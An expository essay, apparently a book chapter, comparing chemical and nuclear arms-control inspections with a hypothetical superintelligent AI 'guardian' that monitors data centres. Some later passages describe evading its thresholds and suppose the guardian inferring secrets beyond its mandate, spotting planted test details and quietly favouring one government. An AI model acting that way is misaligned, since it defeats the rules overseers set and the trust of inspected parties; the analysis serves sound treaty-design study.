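Managed access lets the accused state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The team and its hosts negotiate over each part of the site. The hosts may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off displays. They may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists or their breakdown products, so that the result does not reveal a company's recipe. They may also admit only one inspector to a particularly sensitive room.

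In return, they must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever they have covered or closed off is innocent. They might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable. They may not seek information clearly irrelevant to the accusation, or keep irrelevant material they collect by accident.

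Another option is random selective access, in which the hosts open only some of their buildings but the inspectors choose which. This protects the site's secrets but leaves a calculable chance of missing a violation. If one building out of 20 contains evidence of a violation and the inspectors may enter five, they will miss it three times out of four.

Most of these methods would also suit a guardian's visit to a data centre, except logging off the computers, which would remove nearly everything worth inspecting. At a chemical plant, logging off protects trade secrets but leaves the tanks and pipes to inspect. The restricted chemical analysis is the better model. An instrument could examine the owner's records and report only whether they were consistent with a forbidden training run, without passing on the data or the model. This would still be harder than testing for sarin, a nerve agent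 with no civilian use.

### Why nobody has asked for one

No member requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the convention took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor did anyone request an investigation of alleged use, a related procedure for suspected attacks. The OPCW still keeps inspectors ready. In May 2025, 13 of them practised in Slovakia with real chemical agents.

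Many governments have not made the arrangements that a 12-hour deadline requires. Of the 193 members, 51 had not named a point of entry, 20 had given no usable information about visas for inspectors, and 107 had given no information about which radio frequencies a team could use. These gaps could delay an inspection, but they hardly explain why nobody has asked for one. Governments probably neglect the arrangements because they do not expect to need them.

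An accuser may fear that the inspectors will find nothing. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a site is illegal, and the owner has an even chance of cleaning it up in time. The inspectors will then find proof only 40% of the time. If they find nothing, the probability that the site was illegal is still

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 67%

where 0.4 is the chance of a successful clean-up and 0.2 the chance that the site was innocent all along. The accuser would have good reason to remain suspicious, but the accused would tell everyone that inspectors had cleared it. The accuser would also have exposed some of its intelligence, and might have to defend itself against a charge of abuse.

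Fear of retaliation may also deter accusations. A country with a large chemical industry has many plants that an accused rival could name in return, and each inspection would disrupt work and reveal some information even under managed access. It is hard to know how much this fear matters, because governments rarely say publicly why they did not make an accusation.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) argue in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states do not invoke the procedure when the violator has a great power behind it. This fits Syria, which Russia protected. But Russia would have needed 30 other votes to block an inspection of Syria in the Executive Council, so its protection must have worked mainly outside the procedure, for example through its veto over punishment in the UN Security Council or the trouble it could cause an accuser elsewhere. The theory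 also does not explain why governments have never used the procedure against states with no such ally.

Easier alternatives probably explain more of the record. A member can ask another for clarification, directly or through the council, and must get an answer within ten days. If the answer is inadequate, the council can ask again, and the director-general can set up a group of experts to examine the evidence. Governments have also preferred missions that the host country accepts. The OPCW has carried out special operations in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Germany, Malaysia and Britain. In Ukraine, at the government's request, its teams confirmed that battlefield samples contained CS, a tear gas that the convention forbids in war.

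Missions of this kind work best when the host wants them. By March 2026, the OPCW had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action on alleged chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war. The director-general told the council that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative in such a situation (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

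The procedure may deter cheating without anyone using it, since a state cannot be sure that nobody will ever send inspectors to its secret site. Successful deterrence would leave no trace, so the lack of requests does not show whether the procedure deters cheating. But every year without a request gives a potential cheat more reason to discount the threat. The threat clearly failed in Syria, which is the best available test.

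### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, a few weeks after rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. By joining, it avoided American air strikes. It declared 26 locations connected with its chemical weapons, and its declared chemicals left the country in 2014 to be destroyed. Inspectors later confirmed that those chemicals and all the declared production facilities no longer existed, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

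Syria's declaration was incomplete. From 2014, an OPCW team checked it against other evidence and raised 26 problems, only seven of which had been resolved by May 2026. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified weapons and chemical agents. Investigators also found that Syrian jets had dropped sarin on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in the spring of 2017, more than two years after the declared stockpile was gone. In July 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, along with any weapons it still had, but Syria did neither.

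In December 2024, rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad. The new government promised to help the inspectors, who began visiting suspect sites in March 2025. Many of these had been inaccessible under Assad, according to Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026). The OPCW now has information suggesting that more than 100 additional locations may have been involved in the programme. By May 2026, inspectors had visited just over 20 of them and thought at least four might be sites Syria should have declared. The visited sites are not a random sample, so nobody can yet say how many of the rest should have been declared.

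The search drew on several kinds of evidence. Samples from rotting buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. Scientists from the old programme gave interviews. In January 2026, the government handed over 34 boxes with more than 50,000 pages of documents.

Inspectors made the largest find in May 2026, when they reached several high-priority places near Syria's northern coast and in the centre of the country and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. According to Arab 48, an Arabic news site, Syria's mission to the OPCW reported 54 aerial bombs like those used at Ltamenah, 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those used in Ghouta, and 18 arrests. UN News reported that a Russian diplomat in the Security Council questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame and said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself".

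In August, inspectors confirmed that 42 aerial bombs had been destroyed, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In early November, a team identified equipment probably involved in making or using chemical weapons, and by then the government had handed over more than 100,000 pages, according to the Arabic edition of Asharq Al-Awsat. The search was still going on at the end of November.

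Even with a willing host, inspectors can arrive too late. In August 2025, experts from the old programme told them about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the authorities to leave the cylinders where they were, but postponed its visit because it could not guarantee the team's safety. When the inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders had gone. Officials said that somebody had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors saw parts there that may have come from the cylinders. The government opened an investigation, but until the findings are released, outsiders cannot tell whether this was theft, carelessness or a cover-up.

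*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma, instead of bombing Syrian sites. They bombed the sites seven days after the attack. Under the convention's timetable, inspectors could have been inside a site within five days of Syria receiving notice, so the procedure was fast enough to be a real alternative.

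A short-notice inspection might still have failed. Syria could have used the notice to move its munitions, and the war gave it plausible reasons for delay. More importantly, an accuser has to say where the inspectors should go. For years the OPCW had strong evidence that Syria's declaration was false, but it couldn't tell from discrepancies in the accounts where the weapons were hidden. That information came largely from people and documents that became available only after Assad fell. A request in 2018 would have been worth making, at least to put Syria's response on record, but it would probably have uncovered one site at best.

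### An inspection without an accuser

The proposal from Andersson Sundén and colleagues, researchers associated with Uppsala University, would remove the need for a state to accuse another. It came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, which used a database of 33 arms control agreements. They found that treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organisation about ten times as often as treaties between two states did. They therefore recommend a new international body for AI, with three sources of inspections:

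- Continuous monitoring would use data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and whatever companies volunteered.
- Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when a member state asked or when the monitoring showed something odd.
- Certain anomalies in computing use would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, even if no state had complained.

The monitoring is modelled on the organisation set up to watch for nuclear tests, whose network will have 337 facilities around the world. The automatic trigger goes well beyond that model. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, which is not yet in force, an on-site inspection would need a request from a member state and 30 votes from a council of 51, however clear the signal from the sensors. The researchers leave the calibration of their triggers to later work, and they cannot base it on their historical data,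 because no treaty in force has worked this way.

A guardian could trigger an inspection when a data centre's electricity use differed from what its declared work should need by more than a published threshold. It would also look for signs of undeclared training, such as heavy traffic between chips that were supposed to be running a finished model for separate customers. It could order the owner to preserve the records as soon as it started an inspection. This would deal with the problem of a three-hour training run much better than shortening the 12-hour notice. At a declared site, instruments already in place could keep a copy of the records that the owner could not alter.

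An AI guardian whose inspections did not depend on a complaint would remove several of the obstacles that have probably kept governments from requesting challenge inspections. No diplomat would have to risk an embarrassing mistake, there would be no accuser to punish, and a powerful ally could not stop an inspection by talking a government out of complaining. The same threshold would apply to an American company and a Chinese one. Staffing would also be easier, because a guardian would need few senior AI engineers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of such engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million a year, against $80,000 to $130,000 for international inspectors.

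But the accuser's reluctance is useful. A government that must put its name to an accusation, explain its reasons and risk a finding of abuse will not accuse another lightly. The Executive Council can also stop a request that is plainly groundless. These checks have been strict enough that no such inspection has taken place under the chemical convention. An automatic trigger would start an inspection whenever the threshold was crossed, even if the cause was a broken meter or unusual but lawful work.

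### A hundred innocent searches a year

Suppose the world has 10,000 lawful data centres, and that each has a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm in any year. Then

10,000 × 0.01 = 100

innocent sites will undergo a search every year, or about two a week. Over ten years, the chance that any particular innocent site has at least one search is 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10%.

Most searches will find nothing even if the trigger is very good at recognising violations. Suppose that five more sites are breaking the rules and the trigger has a 90% chance of catching each one. In an average year, 4.5 of the 104.5 searches will find a violation.

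| Yearly false-alarm rate | Innocent sites searched | Share of searches that find a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 82% |

The table assumes that the guardian can reduce false alarms without missing more violations. With a fixed set of instruments, it usually cannot, because an alarm threshold high enough to screen out faulty meters will also screen out some violations. A yearly false-alarm rate of 1% per site is already hard to meet with continuous monitoring. If the guardian takes a reading every hour, each site produces 8,760 readings a year, and no more than about one reading in 870,000 can give a false alarm.

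Greater intelligence should help a guardian recognise innocent explanations, such as a heatwave that raised the cooling load or a new customer who ordered an unusual job. The guardian could also ask the owner for an explanation before it searched, as members of the chemical convention can. An owner who got a question within minutes could often answer it within hours, and if such answers resolved nine false alarms in ten, the 100 searches would fall to ten. The guardian would have to order the owner to preserve records before it asked the question, so that a guilty owner could not use the time to erase them.

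A deliberate attacker would be harder to handle. Somebody planning a rival AI project could tamper with the meters at other companies' data centres to keep the inspectors busy, or study the published thresholds and stay just below them. The guardian could respond with random visits, but those would be searches without suspicion. They would therefore have to count against the agreed quota at declared sites, and the mandate would have to forbid them elsewhere.

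A mandate could also restore some of the caution that the accuser supplied. It could require the guardian to publish how many searches found nothing, compensate the owners of those sites, and submit its reasons for searching to a review for abuse like the Executive Council's. A yearly limit on automatic searches would force the guardian to save them for the strongest cases. The guardian should not be able to change the threshold for a search by itself, because it could then justify searching any site.

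These safeguards suit a list of known data centres, whose owners have agreed to the instruments, but false alarms would be a much bigger problem outside the list. If the guardian looked for hidden sites in the electricity records of ten million businesses, a 1% false-alarm rate would lead to 100,000 searches of innocent businesses a year. Reducing that to 100 would require a rate of one in 100,000. An alarm at an undeclared place would therefore be a reason to investigate further from outside, and a court or council would need more evidence than the alarm before it let inspectors in.

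## What inspectors learn, and who else learns it

When a guardian searches a data centre because of a false alarm, the owner loses a day's work and some confidentiality. The records that rule out a forbidden training run also show who the customers are and when the machines are busy. Collateral information is anything an inspector learns beyond what she came to check. Governments have refused inspections to protect this information, which intelligence services have used inspections to collect.

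### Why some deals have no acceptable level of access

Arms races are expensive and often leave both rivals about where they started, so both would gain from a deal to stop. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that such deals are rare because states seldom let a rival's inspectors look wherever they like, for fear that the inspectors would also learn how to defeat the state they were inspecting. They find the usual explanation, that each side expects the other to cheat in secret, incomplete because such inspections could remove that suspicion.

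Their model has two states. One could arm in secret, and the other offers concessions in return for a promise not to. A deal has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency:** inspectors must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating does not pay.
- **Security:** what the inspectors learn must not help their own state so much that it would rather attack, or build more weapons, than keep the deal.

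If we ignore the discount that states apply to future gains, the transparency requirement is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the value of the deal, which the cheat loses once the programme is discovered. G is what a successful cheat gains compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the programme. In the model, everyone notices a finished weapon, so the cheat loses the deal whether it succeeds or gets caught.

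Suppose λ is 10%, G is 60, k is 1 and S is 10. The right side is then 5, and inspectors need at least a 44% chance of detecting an unfinished programme. If cheats can work faster, raising λ to 15%, inspectors need at least a 76% chance.

More access raises the detection chance τ, but the inspecting state also learns more about where to strike. Suppose that above a detection chance of 60%, it would know enough to prefer an attack. A deal on the slower weapon is then possible at any detection chance between 44% and 60%, but no level of access is acceptable to both sides for the faster one.

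In this model, a deal would always be possible if inspectors learned nothing militarily useful, however tempting it was to cheat. The difficulty of reaching a deal therefore depends on what other secrets inspectors could see at the sites they visit. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing bomb material, which inspectors can check at a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. To check the second ban, inspectors would have to enter many military bases, where the forbidden work looks like ordinary explosives testing.

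Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces because they would have revealed how weak those forces were. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, and that this was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Ministers worried that France would stop relying on Britain's promise to help it against Germany. The naval treaties of the same period avoided this problem because spies and newspapers could follow battleship construction without anyone's permission.

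In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities anywhere and at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such visits itself. The INF Treaty became possible after American engineers found a narrower method, a sensor at the factory gate that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

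In the model, inspectors sometimes miss cheating but never accuse an innocent state. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make deals harder to sustain. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that political uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can also make arms control possible.

### Technology that helps inspectors and spies

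In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman argues that whether a better instrument solves the problem depends on whether it can be used from outside the inspected state's territory, whether it makes hiding easier, and whether the inspected state can confirm what the instrument has collected. She calls this last property demonstrable control.

Commercial satellites do well by these standards. They don't need the inspected country's permission, and listing a base in a treaty reveals little if anyone can already see it in a commercial image. Drones inside the country do badly because they could change course to photograph something else, and their owner might have to reveal how they work to prove that they hadn't. Human inspectors fall somewhere in between, because their hosts can choose their route and confiscate their notes but can't check what they remember.

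Vaynman expects AI analysis to make agreements less likely overall, even though it would help detect violations. A government used to have a fair idea of what it needed to hide. If its rival can combine small pieces of information from many sources, the government no longer knows which pieces are dangerous to reveal, and may withhold them all. The rival could offer reassurance by explaining its software, but that software is usually secret, and even its builders may not be able to explain how a neural network reaches its conclusions.

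### How American spies used the inspectors in Iraq

After the Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM depended heavily on governments for experts, equipment and intelligence. Governments supplied most of its staff and kept paying them, according to The Irish Times' *Blix offers assurances on 'spies'*. As a result, the inspectors could be accused of serving their own countries first.

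In 1996 and 1997, inspectors carried commercial radio scanners into Iraq to listen to the security forces concealing weapons work. Lippman and Gellman (1999) report in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that the recordings went by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. The former inspector Scott Ritter said Washington took over the operation in April 1998, with the approval of UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler. By July, the system was largely automatic, according to a press report reproduced by Global Policy Forum.

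The Iraqis who hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so eavesdropping on them revealed information about both the programmes and his security. The Clinton administration confirmed the eavesdropping in January 1999. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that Washington gave UNSCOM's leaders the intelligence relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Officials blamed Iraq for giving both jobs to the same people.

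Two months later, Gellman (1999) reported a separate operation that was much harder to defend. From March 1996, UNSCOM sent pictures from its video cameras at distant sites to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations that American technicians built and maintained. According to Gellman's sources, these technicians were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas inside the stations, some of which were close to important points in the Iraqi army's microwave network. The antennas picked up ordinary messages between commanders and their troops. One UNSCOM inspector said the commission had no interest in how an Iraqi army corps rotated its soldiers.

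| | Radio scanners | Hidden antennas |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Security forces hiding weapons work | Ordinary army communications |
| Did UNSCOM's chairmen know? | Yes | Reportedly not |
| Use for disarmament | Direct | Little or none |
| American response | Confirmed in January 1999 | No comment on the specific charge |

The evidence for the antennas is detailed, but it comes from anonymous officials and classified documents. Rolf Ekeus, who chaired UNSCOM until 1997, told Gellman that he could not believe the story, because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and should have found anything unusual. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quotes a White House spokesman saying that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, though he would not say whether UNSCOM had been informed.

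Gellman reports that an Iranian agent in Baghdad detected encrypted transmissions and told Tehran that the Americans were probably eavesdropping from the UN's offices. British intelligence intercepted the agent's message and asked Washington for an explanation, but got none.

### What the spying cost

The disclosures made it harder to send inspectors back to Iraq, though they did not end the inspections. Iraq had already stopped cooperating in 1998, and the inspectors left that December, just before American and British air strikes. Arms Control Today cites newspaper reports that information gathered through UNSCOM had helped the United States choose targets for those strikes. If so, Iraq was right to fear that admitting inspectors made the country easier to attack. Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that Butler, Ekeus and the UN secretary-general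 all worried about how the charges would affect future arms control.

A panel of experts recommended changes in March 1999. The UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel* (1999) proposes that the UN employ more of its own inspectors and that the relationship with intelligence services be "one-way only". Governments could give inspectors information but would get none in return, though both sides could still discuss what it meant. The Security Council then replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, under Hans Blix. He recruited from 44 countries and took only a quarter of his team from UNSCOM.

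Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002, almost four years after they had left. Even then, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002), American diplomats were pressing for the right to send their own experts with the UN teams.

The one-way rule also had a drawback. Inspectors who found a suspicious machine had routinely asked the supplier's government about it, which could help that government prosecute illegal exporters. The Institute for Science and International Security agreed that inspectors should not spy but thought it a mistake to forbid all such exchanges. Ekeus later told Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war that the Security Council had dissolved arguably the most successful inspection regime in the history of disarmament. He blamed the British government for this, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*.

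Coe and Vaynman treat Iraq as their clearest case. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at Saddam's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which both concealed weapons programmes and protected Saddam. American intelligence was working with his opponents to overthrow him at the time, so he had good reason to keep inspectors away even after the weapons programmes had stopped. Washington took his refusals as evidence that the programmes continued.

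This explains the later years better than the earlier ones, because until 1995 Iraq really was hiding most of its biological weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman's claim that more access would have prevented the 2003 war is also doubtful. Their evidence that inspectors could have satisfied Washington comes from the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country only after American troops had occupied it.

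### The Hague and Tehran

Spies can steal from an inspectorate without joining it. In April 2018, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, parked a hired car beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with equipment in the boot for breaking into its wireless network. Dutch intelligence stopped them and expelled them from the country, and the Dutch government disclosed the operation that October. At the time of the operation, the OPCW was checking Britain's identification of the nerve agent used to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. Russia denied the accusation and described the men's trip as routine.

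The Dutch government said it had interrupted the attack on the OPCW, so no data is known to have leaked. A guardian with records from every large data centre in the world would be a far more attractive target.

After attackers killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, officials in Tehran suggested that the IAEA had exposed their names. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who ran Iran's atomic energy organisation and had survived one of the attacks, told the IAEA's members in September 2012 that saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. He said that explosives had cut the power lines to Fordow the previous month, and that inspectors had asked the next morning for an unannounced visit.

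In June 2025, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and killed more scientists, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran again accused the agency of helping its enemies, and in early July it suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

The killings and bombings happened, and the IAEA held detailed information about places that the attackers hit. It is only an allegation that the attackers got this information from the agency, whether through a disloyal inspector, a hacker or an official decision. They had other sources. Western intelligence knew about Fordow before the inspectors did, and Israeli agents stole a large archive of nuclear documents from Tehran in 2018. The request for a visit on the morning after the sabotage may have been a coincidence.

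Iran cannot easily prove that a target list drew on an inspector's information, nor can the agency easily show that nobody leaked any. Suspicion does damage even without proof, because Iran has cited it when denying inspectors access.

### A protocol that failed over secrets

Commercial secrets can be as much of an obstacle to inspection as military ones. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides for no inspectors. From 1995, its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. The US negotiator said the protocol would do little to catch cheats and would endanger national security and confidential business information.

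In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Washington thought the draft offered too little transparency and too little security. Biology makes both hard to achieve. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold valuable secrets unrelated to weapons. But the article also lists quarrels over export controls and research into defences against germ weapons, so commercial secrecy was only one cause of the failure. The American chemical industry also had valuable recipes, yet it supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose managed-access rules gave it some protection.

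### What a visit to an AI laboratory gives away

An AI laboratory resembles a vaccine factory more than a missile silo. Its chips and cooling towers are easy to see, but the same machines may serve paying customers, a secret research project and an intelligence agency. An inspector who needs more detail about the work therefore also learns more about all three.

| What the inspector wants to check | What she might examine | What else she might learn |
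|---|---|---|
| The number of chips | Inventories and network cables | How quickly the country could expand its computing power, and where the bottlenecks are |
| Whether a training run stayed under the limit | Records of chip use and network traffic | How often the laboratory runs experiments, and how often they fail |
| What kind of training it was | Code, data and saved copies of the model | Training methods and the model itself |
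| Who rented the chips | Customer accounts | Which military or intelligence projects depend on the site |

Saved copies of a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are the most dangerous thing inspectors could leak. A trillion weights, at one byte each, fit on a portable drive, so an inspector could steal a model far more easily than a warhead. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware could run the model at once or train it further, so a leak from the guardian's own inspections could give a rival AI project much of what it needed.

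Speed worsens the balance between detection and secrecy, because violations that can succeed quickly must be detected more reliably. In the example above, a modest rise in the chance of quick success raised the necessary detection rate from 44% to 76%. Forbidden training runs that take days or hours would raise it much higher, while the mixture of commercial and military secrets reduces how much access a state can safely give.

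AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that these worries are exaggerated. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to code, messages and computing records, and could question staff and inspect the hardware.

The proposal concedes that this would expose trade secrets but argues that states can already steal them. Employees move between companies and take ideas with them, developers share breakthroughs on internal message boards, and foreign governments can bribe staff or hack the networks. If one country raced ahead, its rival would therefore soon obtain its methods. If that is true, the inspectors' reports would add little to what the rival already knew, and the security requirement would be fairly easy to meet.

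This argument has some merit, particularly for training methods that thousands of employees know. But theft takes time and often produces an incomplete or outdated copy, whereas an inspector with access to everything gets the current version. A company can also improve its security against theft, but that wouldn't keep inspectors out if a treaty gave its competitors' government a permanent right to read its files. And a laboratory's commercial methods may leak much faster than its military work, which a government can restrict to a smaller, better-guarded group.

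The argument also weakens the case for inspectors. Spies who can steal a laboratory's code could probably also report a forbidden training run, so the leakier the laboratories are, the less reason there is to put inspectors inside them.

### Separating the answer from the secret

The article in War on the Rocks considers an agreement that would try to protect the secrets rather than accept their loss. The United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance. A joint office would receive a limited set of authentic records, compare them with the number of chips, and ask for access if something looked wrong.

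Such an arrangement would need what the article calls filterability, meaning that the answer to "did this site comply?" must be technically and institutionally separable from everything else at the site. The inspected party must also be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. An inspector's promise to ignore irrelevant information would not be enough. The factory-gate sensor under the INF Treaty came close to this standard, but the article concedes that nobody yet knows whether AI monitoring could meet it against a determined state.

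The amount of information in a report roughly measures how much the filter lets through. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a data centre that reports once a month whether it stayed under the limit sends at most 12 bits a year. If it instead reports every hour what percentage of its chips are busy, it can send up to about 58,000 bits a year, and the readings may show when each experiment began, stalled and restarted.

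An inspector who can choose her questions can also work out precise figures from yes-or-no answers. Suppose she asks whether a training run used more than half the permitted computation, then, depending on the answer, whether it used more than a quarter or three-quarters, and so on. Ten answers would give the size of the run to within about a thousandth of the permitted range. A mandate should therefore fix the questions in advance, or at least limit how many the guardian may ask.

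Even a good filter may become less effective over time. War on the Rocks warns that the software used to detect forbidden training can also be used to draw conclusions from apparently harmless records, especially when they are combined with power use, satellite images, job advertisements and chip deliveries. The inspected party has to consider what a rival could infer from those records today or from stored copies in ten years, with better software.

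Inspectors expose more secrets when they collect more information, but collecting less leaves doubts that domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand still more inspections.

### An inspector that needs very little data

A superintelligent guardian would be extremely good at this kind of inference. Suppose its mandate lets it measure only a data centre's electricity use. It might work out from changes in the load when a training run began and how often it crashed. It could compare those dates with the company's hiring and chip orders to estimate what kind of model the company was building. If work surged during an international crisis, it might infer which customer was the defence ministry. The guardian would then have learned most of what the limits on its data collection were meant to protect, without breaking those limits.

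A monthly yes-or-no answer provides at most twelve bits of information a year, however intelligent the reader, though a reader who already knows a great deal can choose questions whose answers settle much more. Narrow collection is therefore still worth having, and it would still keep cameras out of people's homes. But somebody has to examine the raw records to produce each answer. If the guardian does so itself, it sees the secrets that the filter keeps from other states.

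That may be tolerable for military secrets. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party with full access could avoid the dilemma by revealing only whether a state was complying. A guardian strong enough to stop any rival AI project would hardly need a map of a country's air defences to get its way. The country's more immediate worry would be its neighbour or the guardian's builders. Coe and Vaynman point out that a third party helps only if both sides believe it is impartial and has not been infiltrated, and they cite UNSCOM as a case where that belief would have been mistaken.

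The safeguards would therefore have to be mostly rules about what the guardian may keep, disclose and do, and each of these is harder to enforce than a physical barrier.

A retention rule could require the guardian to delete raw records after, say, 90 days. UNSCOM's eavesdroppers had an informal version of such a rule. According to the press report on Global Policy Forum, the team would "dump" anything it found about Saddam's personal safety, but Iraq had no way to check. A guardian could also delete a file but remember its contents. One possible solution is to run a separate copy of the inspecting software inside the data centre, let it send out one of a few permitted answers, and then erase it. The owner can wipe a computer's memory, but not a human inspector's. The owner would still have to make sure the equipment had no hidden channel to the outside. If Gellman's sources were right, Iraqi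 technicians handled the relay stations for years without finding the antennas.

Deletion would also destroy evidence. The inquiry into Tokai's missing plutonium had to go back 25 years, and the guardian might detect a slow or clever violation only by comparing old records with new ones. The owner could instead store the records under seal while the guardian kept a short cryptographic fingerprint of them that would expose any later alteration. The guardian could ask for the originals if it had grounds, and it would hold no archive for a hacker to steal.

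The guardian could follow the UN panel's one-way rule and announce only whether a site had complied. This works well as long as sites comply. If the guardian accuses a state of building a rival, the accused state will want to see the evidence, and other states will not want to take the guardian's word for it. A small court could examine the details in private, but every judge and clerk would be another person an intelligence service could try to recruit. The guardian's questions can also disclose information. If it asks a manufacturer who bought a particular chip, the manufacturer learns that the guardian is interested in that chip.

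One advantage of rules on use is that actions are easier to observe than knowledge. If the guardian may use inspection data only to prevent a rival AI project, then a company whose unpublished method suddenly appears in a competitor's product can make a specific complaint. Owners could test the rule by planting harmless false details in records irrelevant to compliance and checking whether they appear elsewhere. But a superintelligence might well recognise the false details. It could also use what it knew in ways that nobody would connect with an inspection, such as giving one government slightly better advice than another.

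## When an inspected party refuses

Rules about what inspectors may keep do not help if the owner refuses to let them in or ignores what they find. The American strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in January 1961, when negotiators were arguing over how to detect secret nuclear tests, in an article titled "After Detection—What?" He pointed out that a government planning such a test would also consider how other countries could respond once they knew, and would go ahead if it expected to discourage, avoid or survive that response. Iklé (1960) had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection deters only a government that expects the consequences to outweigh its gains.

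Iklé doubted that the consequences of being caught would be severe enough to deter cheating, according to *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts, 2001). He expected little from world opinion because people soon forget, and he thought sanctions would worry cautious governments more than reckless ones. A military response might only restore the situation that would have existed without the treaty, for example if the injured country resumed its own tests. Iklé considered this a weak deterrent, because the cheat gains if nobody notices and is no worse off if somebody does. A punitive response, such as a large military build-up, would leave the cheat weaker than if it had kept its word, but the injured countries would have to pay for the build-up and accept a more dangerous arms race.

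Forty years later, Roberts found that governments had many more tools, including specialised inspectorates and better-designed sanctions. Yet he found few cases in which they had brought a determined violator back into compliance without a change of regime. Part of the reason is that a single violation does not threaten most members of a worldwide treaty. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's violations, as did East Asian governments in Iraq's. Libya became a partial exception in 2003, when it gave up its secret weapons programmes after talks with the United States and Britain.

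### North Korea's mismatched samples

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992, nearly five years late. Its first declaration, in May, listed a plant at Yongbyon that extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel. Fischer (1997) writes in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* that North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had run the plant only once, in 1990.

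The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the plant's waste. Extraction separates used fuel into plutonium and waste, so their isotopes should match if they come from the same fuel, but these did not. In the IAEA's (1993) briefing to the UN Security Council, its director-general, Hans Blix, compared them to two gloves from different pairs. The mismatch meant that there had to be other plutonium and waste that the inspectors had not sampled. The samples also suggested that North Korea had run the plant several times, but the inspectors could not tell from them whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

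American satellite images pointed to two places where the missing waste might be. Extracting a kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is much harder to hide than the plutonium itself. North Korea had covered one site with earth, erased the road to it and planted trees on top. At the other, IAEA officials had visited what their hosts called a one-storey building and had seen only military equipment. Images from the time of its construction showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden.

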